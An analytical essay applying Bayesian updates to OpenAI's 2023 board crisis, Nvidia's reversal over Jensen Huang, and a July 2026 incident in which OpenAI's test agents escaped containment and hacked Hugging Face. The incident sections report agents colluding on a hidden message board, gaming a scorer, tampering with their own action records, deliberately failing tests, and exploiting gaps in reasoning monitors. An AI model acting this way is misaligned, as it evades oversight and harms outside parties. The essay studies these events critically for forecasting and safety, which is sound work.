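Others saw the dismissal as a plot. The investor Ron Conway called it a coup on the first day. Some blamed effective altruism, a movement Toner and McCauley had ties to, and others blamed D'Angelo, whose company had its own chatbot service. But on 21 November The New York Times reported that Altman had himself tried to push Toner off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that week that the crisis was mainly a battle for control of the board.

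Bloomberg drew attention to Altman's side ventures, including his attempts to raise money in the Middle East for a chip company. Few people publicly defended the board's own explanation, that Altman had been dishonest, because the board gave no details that anyone could check.

### What came out later

In December 2023 OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that it had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

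WilmerHale also found that the board had acted hastily, without warning key outsiders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company and had acted within their legal discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined it as three new outside directors were appointed.

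Mowshowitz doubted that the investigation was serious. He cited a Washington Post report in which someone interviewed for it complained that the lawyers offered no way to share information confidentially. Employees who told the lawyers that Altman had misled people therefore had to accept that he might find out. This makes the summary better evidence about the board's motives, which its former members could describe freely, than about Altman's behaviour.

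Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors in his attempt to remove her. Taylor, by then the chair, replied that he was disappointed to see her revisit these issues, and pointed to the WilmerHale review. Altman had apologised in March for how he handled a dispute with a former director, and a person familiar with his view had told The New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

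In an October 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors in 2023, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Much of the memo's evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

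When The New York Times first reported in March 2024 that Murati and Sutskever had been important sources for the board, Murati denied the claims, and Sutskever's lawyer said his client had not approached the directors about Altman. Both statements may have been narrowly accurate if the directors had made the first approach. But anyone who took them to mean that neither executive had complained would have been wrong.

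Musk's suit accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that he lost in May 2026, and Mowshowitz's *AI #169* says he lost because he had waited too long to sue. A late claim fails whether or not it has merit, so the loss is almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio of about 1) about whether OpenAI kept to its purpose or whether Altman was honest with his directors. The suit added evidence mainly by putting people such as Sutskever under oath.

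### Grading the early explanations

| Explanation | Later evidence | Grade as a reason for the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over safety | WilmerHale rejected it, though Toner said Altman gave inaccurate information about safety processes | Mostly wrong |
| Secret technical advance | WilmerHale found no concern about the pace of development, and neither Toner nor Sutskever made it a main reason | Almost certainly wrong |
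| Plot | Sutskever had waited for a favourable majority, and Altman had been trying to remove Toner | Right about the secrecy, weak on the motive |
| Side ventures | Toner complained that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the startup fund | A small part of the complaint about candour |
| Dishonesty | WilmerHale, Toner and Sutskever all support it as the board's reason | Right |

The board's first public statement gave the best explanation for Altman's dismissal. People had some reason to doubt it, because boards often give polite or misleading reasons for firing an executive, but this statement was unusually harsh. A board that wanted only to avoid trouble could have thanked Altman and wished him well.

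People who suspected a dispute about safety were partly right. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety processes have a safety problem, even if they agree with all his product decisions. WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account are therefore compatible if safety was one of the subjects on which the board distrusted Altman, rather than a separate reason for dismissing him.

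The grades concern why the directors acted. The directors could have sincerely believed that Altman was deceiving them and still have been mistaken, so the probability that he was deceiving them should be estimated separately.

### Three claims about the same five days

A forecaster can use the crisis to evaluate three claims that people often run together:

1. The board of November 2023 could make a dismissal last if it handled the dismissal competently.
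2. Altman generally gave that board accurate and sufficient information.
3. When a nonprofit controls an AI lab, its control usually fails in a serious conflict with the lab's commercial interests.

The first is about a mechanism, the second about a disposition and the third about a rate. The probabilities below are rough judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

On paper the board had complete power, but Altman had the loyalty of the staff and the investors, so 50% is a reasonable starting probability that the board was strong. The earlier example of an invented lab used a 70% chance of a return if the board is weak and 10% if it is strong. With those likelihoods, Altman's return lowers the probability that the board was strong to 12.5%, with a range from about 7% to 22%.

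Two days earlier, on Sunday night, the evidence had favoured the board, which had held out through a weekend of pressure and appointed a new chief executive. If a strong board had a 95% chance of getting that far and a weak one a 50% chance, a forecaster should have raised their probability that the board was strong from 50% to about 66%. That would have been a sensible estimate while the event was unfinished, and anyone who had reached 95% by then would have had to lower their estimate much further afterwards.

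Most chief executives keep their boards adequately informed, so the forecaster might start with a 75% probability that Altman did. Over several years, a candid chief executive might have a 1% chance of being dismissed with a public accusation like this one, and an uncandid one a 5% chance. The accusation is then five times as likely if Altman was not candid, which lowers the probability that he was to about 38% on Friday.

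The probability should have recovered somewhat over the next four days. The board still gave no examples, which was more likely if it had none, and a ratio of 1.5 in Altman's favour seems fair. The staff letter deserves less weight, perhaps 1.3, because employees may support a leader who misleads his directors, and most of them had never seen what he told the board. Together, these two ratios bring the probability back to about 54%. If the ratio for the original accusation ranged from 2 to 10, the result would range from 75% down to 37%.

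**Nonprofit control in general.** Start again at 50%, and suppose that control fails at 70% of such labs if the claim is true and at 30% if it is false. These figures agree with the 50% for OpenAI's own board, since their average is 50%. Altman's return doesn't prove that control had failed at OpenAI, so the calculation has to include the chance that a board with real power would lose anyway:

P(return | control usually fails) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52

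P(return | control usually works) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

The ratio is about 1.9, which raises the probability from 50% to 65%. Even someone certain that nonprofit control had failed at OpenAI could go no higher than 70%, because one failure is only 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, times as likely if such control usually fails as if it usually works. This limit depends on the difference between the failure rates under the two hypotheses, as it did in Alexander's lab-leak example. With failure rates of 60% and 40%, the probability would rise to 57.5% instead of 65%, and with 80% and 20% it would rise to 72.5%.

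Confidence in the first claim should change most because the crisis tested it directly. The board tried to use its power and failed in public. The crisis was only indirect evidence about Altman's candour, since outsiders saw the accusation but not the conversations behind it. Confidence in the third claim should change least because it covers labs that were not involved, and OpenAI could be unusual.

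Evidence from companies outside AI is a reason to keep the third update small. A nonprofit foundation has controlled the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk for decades, and in October 2025 the company's chair and most of its independent directors announced their departure after a dispute with the foundation. AI labs may be harder to control than drug makers, because researchers can take much of a lab's value with them when they leave, while a drug maker's patents and factories stay behind. But a forecaster who believes this is relying more on an argument about the industry than on what happened during the five days at OpenAI.

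### How the later evidence changes the numbers

| Evidence so far | Board could make a dismissal last | Altman was candid with it | Nonprofit control usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| After the five days | 12.5% (7–22%) | 54% (37–75%) | 65% (57.5–72.5%) |
| After the WilmerHale summary, March 2024 | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| After Toner's account, May 2024 | 22% | 28% | 61% |
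| End of 2025 | 26% | 21% | 65% |

The WilmerHale summary partly restores the case that the board had real power. Even a strong board might lose if it surprised its main partner and refused to explain itself, so the chance that Altman would return despite a strong board should rise from 10% to perhaps 20%. That raises the probability of the first claim from 12.5% to 22% and lowers that of the third from 65% to 61%. Sutskever's testimony about inexperience and haste is a reason to raise the chance of Altman's return despite a strong board a little more, to 25%, which puts the first claim at 26%.

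The summary doesn't change the estimate of Altman's candour. Its conclusion that he didn't have to be removed is mildly favourable to him. But a company that wanted to clear its chief executive of misleading the board would surely have published a finding that he hadn't, and OpenAI published no such finding.

Toner's account should get a ratio of about 3 against Altman. She was a party to the quarrel, but she gave specific examples that OpenAI could have refuted individually. Part of that 3 reverses the benefit Altman got earlier from the board's silence, since the board turned out to have had examples. Sutskever's 52-page memo, which accuses Altman of lying, should count for less, perhaps 1.5, even though it sounds more damaging. The directors had read it before they acted, so it is largely the basis for the accusation that the forecaster has already counted. It does show that two senior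 executives who worked with Altman every day had supplied material for the case against him.

These steps lower the probability that Altman was candid to 21%. With ratios between 2 and 5 for Toner, between 1.2 and 2 for Sutskever, and the earlier range for the accusation, the probability could be from about 6% to 55%. Much of the record comes from people who wanted him gone, and a full report from WilmerHale could still change the estimate substantially.

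For the third claim, what OpenAI did with its nonprofit afterwards is at least as relevant as the crisis. In December 2024 the company proposed that the nonprofit sell its controlling shares to the for-profit side, and in May 2025 it backed away from the plan, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54*. OpenAI completed a different arrangement in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors but held only about a quarter of its shares. The attempt to end nonprofit control might have a ratio of 1.8 in favour of the claim. The retreat might have a ratio of 0.7, since the nonprofit kept control but needed help from two state governments to do so. Along with the small adjustment for Sutskever's testimony, these ratios bring the claim back to 65%.

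The crisis itself changed the estimate of the board's power the most. But by the end of 2025, the estimate of Altman's candour had changed the most overall, mainly because of testimony that got much less attention than his dismissal.

### Bad design or bad execution

People who blame the design think any board in the same position would have lost. OpenAI's value lay in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and the directors controlled neither. Mowshowitz adds that Altman owned no shares in the company, so he had no stake to lose if his fight to return destroyed it. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had an interest in that conclusion, since it makes their defeat less of a personal failure, but they had also tried hard to make the system work.

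On the opposing view, the directors wasted a strong position. They could have prepared a list of examples, told Microsoft in advance, and secured a successor who would stand by the decision. Murati, their first choice, was soon working to bring Altman back. Public sympathy seemed to shift towards the board whenever a plausible account of its reasons appeared, so an explanation on the first day might have kept some staff from signing the letter.

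The board did have reasons to surprise everyone. Altman was trying to remove a director, the board had been unable to agree on new members, and its majority might not have lasted. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have fought off any slower attempt, the governance design was partly responsible for the haste. Mowshowitz thinks the board made a massive error in not expecting a fight, but he also notes that dismissed chief executives rarely risk destroying the company to get back, citing Uber and WeWork as comparisons. Some of the directors' decisions look foolish only because Altman took that risk and it worked.

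The disagreement is over the probability that a board with real power would have lost after acting as this one did. Someone who puts it at 70% thinks the manner of the dismissal explains everything. Altman's return was then equally likely under a good design and a bad one, so it should not change their view of the design. If the probability is near zero, his return is almost proof that the board had no real power. The 25% used above leans towards blaming the design, because a safeguard for rare emergencies should work for the inexperienced, hurried people who will probably use it.

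None of these numbers applies directly to OpenAI's later boards. Mowshowitz thought the directors who joined in March 2024 had the standing their predecessors lacked, but no apparent technical understanding of AI. They might be better able to win a fight with Altman, but less likely to notice problems that would justify one.

### Jensen Huang's departure and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days OpenAI announced a deal for him to return under a mostly new board. These events are probably stronger evidence about the board's power than about Altman's honesty. The board had the legal authority to remove him but could not make the removal last against opposition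 from staff and investors. Because it gave the public few details to support its accusation, observers at the time had more reason to lose confidence in the board's ability to constrain the company than to change their view of Altman.

Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* points out that when Huang resigned, no public evidence had established the more serious allegations: that he knowingly took part in an intelligence operation or that Nvidia's secrets had leaked.

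On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to reinstate Huang. The next day he told employees they had removed Huang over personal conduct and a "lack of candor". On 23 November the same directors voted unanimously to bring him back, and the Center for AI Safety covered his return in a newsletter dated 24 November in its archive.

Nvidia's directors, like OpenAI's, complained about candour and then backed down, but the pressure on them came from different people. President Trump said he had called into a board meeting to argue for Huang, and investors had watched the share price plunge. The price rose by more than 31% on the day Huang returned. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes one recruiter who thought the board had advertised its incompetence and another who thought it had to restore stability. Shiva Rajgopal, a professor at Columbia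 Business School, told CBS News he didn't know whether any board could have refused the president.

Nvidia's case counts against the idea that OpenAI's board lost only because it was clumsy. Nvidia's directors had outside lawyers, gave staff a reason and held out for more than a week, but they also gave way. A forecaster might therefore lower the chance that a strong board would have lost at OpenAI from 25% back to 20%, which returns the first claim to 22% and raises the third to 66%. The changes are small because Nvidia's board had a call from a president, and few boards will face that kind of pressure.

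Nvidia also had no nonprofit above it, so people who concluded in 2023 that ordinary corporate boards are better at resisting a founder should be less sure now. But a reversal means something different at each company. Nvidia's directors were supposed to serve shareholders, and Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Kahn that they had done this well, judging by the market's reaction. OpenAI's directors had a duty to a mission, and giving in to investors and staff could defeat the purpose of having those directors.

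The board's new statement that it was "satisfied" with Huang's candour is weak evidence that he had been candid, because directors who had decided to take him back would have said much the same whatever he had told them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say* notes that the board's own investigation was still under way.

The return overturned some confident readings within days. On 19 November, Mowshowitz wrote "He is incorrect" about Huang's belief that he wasn't finished. Traders did no better. *Kalshi Traders Give Jensen Huang 33% Chance of Leaving Nvidia CEO Role* (International Business Times) reports that on 9 November traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of Huang leaving before 2027 at 18%. He resigned that week. The night before his reinstatement, markets put his chance of returning at 11%, according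 to *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Those forecasts have Brier scores of 1.34 and 1.58, far worse than a coin toss.

That doesn't make 11% a foolish price, because few chief executives return after their boards remove them over their conduct. Tian lists Mark Hurd of HP, Harry Stonecipher of Boeing and Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's among those who lost their jobs over relationships. Suppose someone put the chance of a return within weeks at 5% before 2023, and held that view as firmly as if it came from ten cases. By Lévêque's formula for repeated occasions, Altman's return would have raised the estimate to about 14% for the next star founder of an AI company, and Huang's would raise it again to about 21%. If the 5% had the weight of only two cases, the figures would be 37% and 52.5%. These estimates are probably too high, because founders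 who left and stayed away should also be counted but are easier to forget.

A reader in the first week could have seen that neither contest was over. Altman was negotiating for his job throughout the weekend, and Huang had offered to return, which the board refused on 17 November. As long as the person who lost the job is still fighting for it and has powerful allies, the departure is better evidence of what the board wants than of what it can enforce.

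## Worked case: the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

Details of the break-in became public in stages over six weeks, so people who made up their minds on the first day had much less information than those who waited.

Hugging Face gave the first public account in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected an intrusion earlier that week and believed an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. The agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had shut them out, brought in forensic specialists and told the police, but it didn't know whose agents they were or which model powered them.

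On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The test environment should have kept them off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts at four other online services, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On the same day, the technology chief of the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had hacked one of Modal's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

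The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and three outside researchers published their own. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had set up a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

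They also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

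### Eight days without noticing

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the alarm that led OpenAI to its agents went off on 19 July. Even that alarm was about what the agents were doing inside OpenAI, and staff connected it with Hugging Face only the next day. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that they had several earlier chances:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
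|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled later alerts didn't know about the board or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network during a test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service and overloaded it | Staff took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
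| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. They may be less damning than they look, because almost any investigation of a failure finds some, and nobody has counted the alerts from those months that led to no incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a less dramatic admission that is harder to excuse. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which it had deliberately weakened the safeguards. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging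 Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying this incident.

OpenAI's employees couldn't have watched everything themselves. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report in which people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that it often runs several tests at once, each producing enormous amounts of data. That volume explains why no person was watching, but it is also the reason to have automated monitors. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that checking agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

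### What the outside reviewers could and could not see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but invited them back twice when gaps in the data became clear. They had only about 285 records on the first two visits, and they revised their report substantially after getting the rest.

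OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The review therefore covered almost none of the warnings from May and June. It also covered almost nothing about the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or its planned fixes. The review is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it provides almost no independent check on how OpenAI supervised them. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of that supervision, which is more credible when it admits mistakes than when it describes remedies.

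The reviewers also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Without that access, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

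There was too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and inspected only a small number of excerpts themselves. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and accepted the attackers' account too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

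OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' report, but the reviewers could say whether the removals mattered. They said nothing important was missing except what they had marked, such as some details of how OpenAI had trained the main model. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The reviewers established that OpenAI had told the agents to use one specified method and warned them that any other would fail.

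Some readers thought OpenAI was getting too much credit for these arrangements. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the review on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US government investigators have after a plane crash.

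### Cowen's three updates and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, listed three ways the break-in might change someone's mind:

1. It happened sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which is a reason to worry more.
2. A supposedly inferior Chinese AI model seemed to do well at defending Hugging Face, which is a reason to worry less.
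3. As far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, which is also a reason to worry less.

Cowen thought the net effect was indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the second and third points.

Scott Alexander, who argues for small updates, wrote about the break-in twice on Astral Codex Ten. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, he found nothing "conceptually new or surprising" in it. He argued that models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers, so sooner or later one would hack in order to cheat. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he answered Cowen and admitted that he struggled to understand people who had updated at all.

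On Cowen's second point, Alexander replied that the Chinese model hadn't defended anything, because Hugging Face used it to work out from its logs what had happened after the agents had already got what they wanted. He is right about that model, but Hugging Face also credits AI tools with spotting the intrusion, so a weaker version of Cowen's point still holds. Alexander also said that Hugging Face, whose business benefits from freely available models, had its own reasons to present the incident as a victory for one of them.

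He was harsher about the third point. If doctors tell you that you have cancer and your first symptom is a mild cough, the mildness isn't reassuring, because you already know how cancer progresses. He thought people likewise know how much damage hacking can do, so one harmless case hardly matters.

This conclusion is hasty, because what people know about the damage comes mostly from human hackers, who usually want money or secrets, while these agents were trying to pass a test. If 10% of escapes by such agents do serious harm, the chance that the first case is harmless is 90%. If half of them do, the chance is 50%. A harmless first case is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the lower figure is right. Cowen's third point deserves some weight, but not enough to cancel a large update in the other direction.

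Alexander mostly kept to his rule. He barely changed his beliefs about AI, and he used the event to rally people who already wanted change, a use he had allowed. But his method begins with an estimate made in advance, and he cites none in either post. He comes closest when he mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. *AI 2027* warned that training agents to succeed at tasks would teach them to pursue success in ways nobody intended. It did predict the mechanism, but we can't infer from it how likely he thought it was that agents would break into another company by the summer of 2026.

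People who knew the subject well disagreed with him. One of the outside investigators, in a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. Describing the event more exactly resolves some of the disagreement. That an agent would cheat was fairly predictable, but it was much less predictable that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to do it while their developer failed to notice.

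Commentators also disagreed about what the attack revealed about the models. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model wasn't malicious and was doing what its training had optimised it to do. Alexander agreed with that description but thought people were wrong to take comfort from it, because an AI that pursues its task too literally is exactly what safety researchers had warned about.

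Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned against concluding that current methods of making models behave well don't work, since OpenAI might not have applied them to the main model. When he wrote, OpenAI hadn't said whether it had. But about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, so the problem wasn't limited to an unfinished prototype.

### Whether OpenAI deserved credit for owning up

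OpenAI announced its responsibility one day after discovering it. Alexander praised this in his first post but asked whether the company had confessed only because the police would have found out anyway and, if so, how many similar incidents had stayed secret.

A detail in OpenAI's August report makes the pessimistic answer more likely. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face said its investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Hugging Face might have needed a while to work out what the name meant, but OpenAI could no longer expect the secret to last.

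Beth Barnes of METR gave OpenAI credit for two other practices. It tests its models with their refusals turned down, which shows what they can do but increases the risk of an accident. A less responsible company could skip such tests. OpenAI also avoids training its models to hide bad intentions from the monitors that read their reasoning. Both practices are good reasons to think better of OpenAI, but neither is evidence of whether it tells the public when something goes wrong.

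Others suspected that OpenAI was advertising. A story about models too clever to contain might impress customers and investors, and OpenAI's first statement did mention their "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But the company can't have invented the attack, because Hugging Face reported it first. The timing was also bad for OpenAI, which was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alexander thought OpenAI's decision to pause some training also counted against the theory, though he promised to admit his mistake if the pause turned out to have an ordinary technical cause. A company can still try to benefit from a real embarrassment, so the suspicion is a reason to discount OpenAI's praise of its models, but not what it admitted about the attack.

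### Four claims on the evidence of 21 July

These four claims are specific enough to update on the break-in:

1. Before the break-in, OpenAI was supervising its dangerous tests less closely than it easily could have.
2. OpenAI discloses serious failures even when nobody is about to expose them.
3. At least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were supervising their own dangerous tests just as loosely.
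4. By the end of 2028, AI agents acting without human direction will cause a disaster that kills at least ten people or does at least $1 billion of damage.

The probabilities that follow are again rough judgements. On 21 July the evidence consisted of the two companies' statements and little else.

Suppose a reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI supervised its agents loosely. If a loosely supervised lab had a 10% chance of an incident like this over the summer and a closely supervised one had a 2% chance, the incident was five times as likely under loose supervision, which raises the reader's probability to 83%. OpenAI's statement that its own security team had discovered the activity was slightly reassuring, but it came five days after Hugging Face's announcement, so it shouldn't change the result much.

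**Disclosure.** In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* recounts that the company told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because the forum held no customer data. That was already a reason for doubt, so a forecaster might start at 40%.

A company that discloses failures unprompted would almost certainly have announced this one, say with a probability of 95%. But a more secretive company might have announced it too, since the victim had gone public and called the police. If the probability of that is 70%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises the probability that OpenAI is the more open kind of company from 40% to 48%. People who praised OpenAI's openness on 21 July were mostly overlooking how likely a secretive company was to make the same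 announcement.

**Other labs.** The leading labs build similar systems, so a weakness at one suggests a weakness at others. Start at 50% again, and suppose OpenAI had a 75% chance of supervising its tests loosely if the claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false. These figures average to the 50% starting point for the first claim. Someone certain that OpenAI's supervision was loose would then give this claim 75%, and someone certain that it wasn't would give it 25%. At 83% confidence in the first claim, the result is

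0.83 × 75% + 0.17 × 25% = 67%

Readers who think OpenAI is unusual among AI labs should change their beliefs less. Alexander quotes the writer Fiora Starlight, who argues that OpenAI's way of training models keeps producing failures like this. Alexander thinks the more common view is that all the labs are about equally reckless. Someone who shares Starlight's view might use 60% and 40% instead of 75% and 25%, and would reach only 57%.

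This example starts with a 15% forecast of **severe harm**, meaning a disaster by 2028. If agents had a 60% chance of breaking into companies by mid-2026 with a disaster coming, and a 30% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the forecast rises to 26%. Cowen's third point then lowers it slightly. If the first serious break-in had an 85% chance of being harmless with a disaster coming, and a 95% chance without one, the ratio is 0.89 and the forecast falls to 24%.

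Alexander would presumably use other numbers. Someone who thought such a break-in was 90% likely in the dangerous world and 80% likely in the safer one would get a ratio of about 1.1 from the break-in and 0.89 from its harmlessness. These almost cancel, leaving the forecast at 15%. So Alexander's indifference and the investigator's alarm can both follow from Bayes' rule, because the two disagree about how likely the break-in was if AI agents are not about to cause a disaster.

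### The same claims in late August

| Claim | Before | 21 July | Late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI supervised its tests too loosely | 50% | 83% (67–91%) | 98% (89–99.5%) |
| OpenAI discloses failures without being forced | 40% | 48% (40–56%) | 53% (36–69%) |
| At least two other labs were as loose | 50% | 67% (58–70%) | 93% (85–97%) |
| Agents cause a disaster by the end of 2028 | 15% | 24% (15–39%) | 27% (18–43%) |

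The ranges show what happens when the most doubtful inputs change.

The August reports nearly settled the first claim, raising its probability from 83% to 98%. The missed warnings justify a ratio of only about 2, because investigators would probably have found some at a careful lab too. The absence of monitors justifies a higher ratio, perhaps 5, because a careful lab would be unlikely to leave a tool it already used elsewhere out of its most dangerous tests. The agents' skill at escaping doesn't excuse OpenAI here, since the claim is about whether it was watching them, not whether its containment was strong enough.

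The probability of the second claim hardly changed, but the reasons for it did. Learning that Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server should have raised readers' estimate of the chance that a secretive company would confess, from 70% to about 90%. That removes nearly all the credit OpenAI earned in July and brings the probability back to 41%. OpenAI then published the warnings it had missed in May and June, which the outside reviewers had no mandate to examine. A ratio of 2 in its favour seems fair. Modal's technology chief disclosed the hacking of Modal's customer, and OpenAI described similar activity the same day but didn't name the company. A ratio of 0.8 for this brings the probability to 53%.

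In mid-September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some further incidents only after outsiders made them public, and that its agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses since May (The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed part of the May activity and had told Hugging Face privately about the rest. In one of the other cases, Reuters' sources said that staff had been slow to realise that their own AI was responsible, which is a failure to notice rather than to disclose. A ratio of 0.6 for this evidence would cancel the earlier small gain and return the claim to its starting probability of 40%. If California proves that OpenAI publicly understated how often it lost control of its agents, the probability should fall well below 40%.

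The probability of the third claim rose most in August, but the reports on Hugging Face contributed little to the increase. Even certainty about OpenAI could raise it only to 75%. The rest of the increase came from Anthropic and Meta, which had by then disclosed break-ins by their own models. The two disclosures get a combined ratio of 5, rather than 5 each, because they shared a contractor. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) declared that labs could no longer guarantee to contain their agents. That may well be true, but it is a different claim, because a lab that can't guarantee containment can still notice an escape within minutes.

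The evidence about severe harm was mixed, and a ratio of 1.5 seems reasonable. During the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, and a few volunteered to fail their own tests to help the group. Such behaviour would be very dangerous in agents with a more harmful goal.

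However, many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, and none had the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI found in later tests that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Some agents also refused to take part. A ratio of 0.8 for this evidence takes into account that OpenAI ran the tests itself. Together, the two ratios raise the forecast only from 24% to 27%, so the strangest details revealed that summer should have changed it less than the break-in itself did.

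### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's response is evidence that the company will accept a large commercial loss when its safeguards fall behind its models. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the model that led the attack. In August it announced that it had paused one stage of training for models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. In late September, after another model got around its security, it paused training of its most advanced models. Days later it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

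Stopping work on the prototype is weak evidence, since OpenAI had never planned to sell it. The August pause was a bigger sacrifice, but it came when the company was under intense scrutiny. OpenAI also said that it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of what its next model could do, so not all of the delay was a response to the break-in. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 60%.

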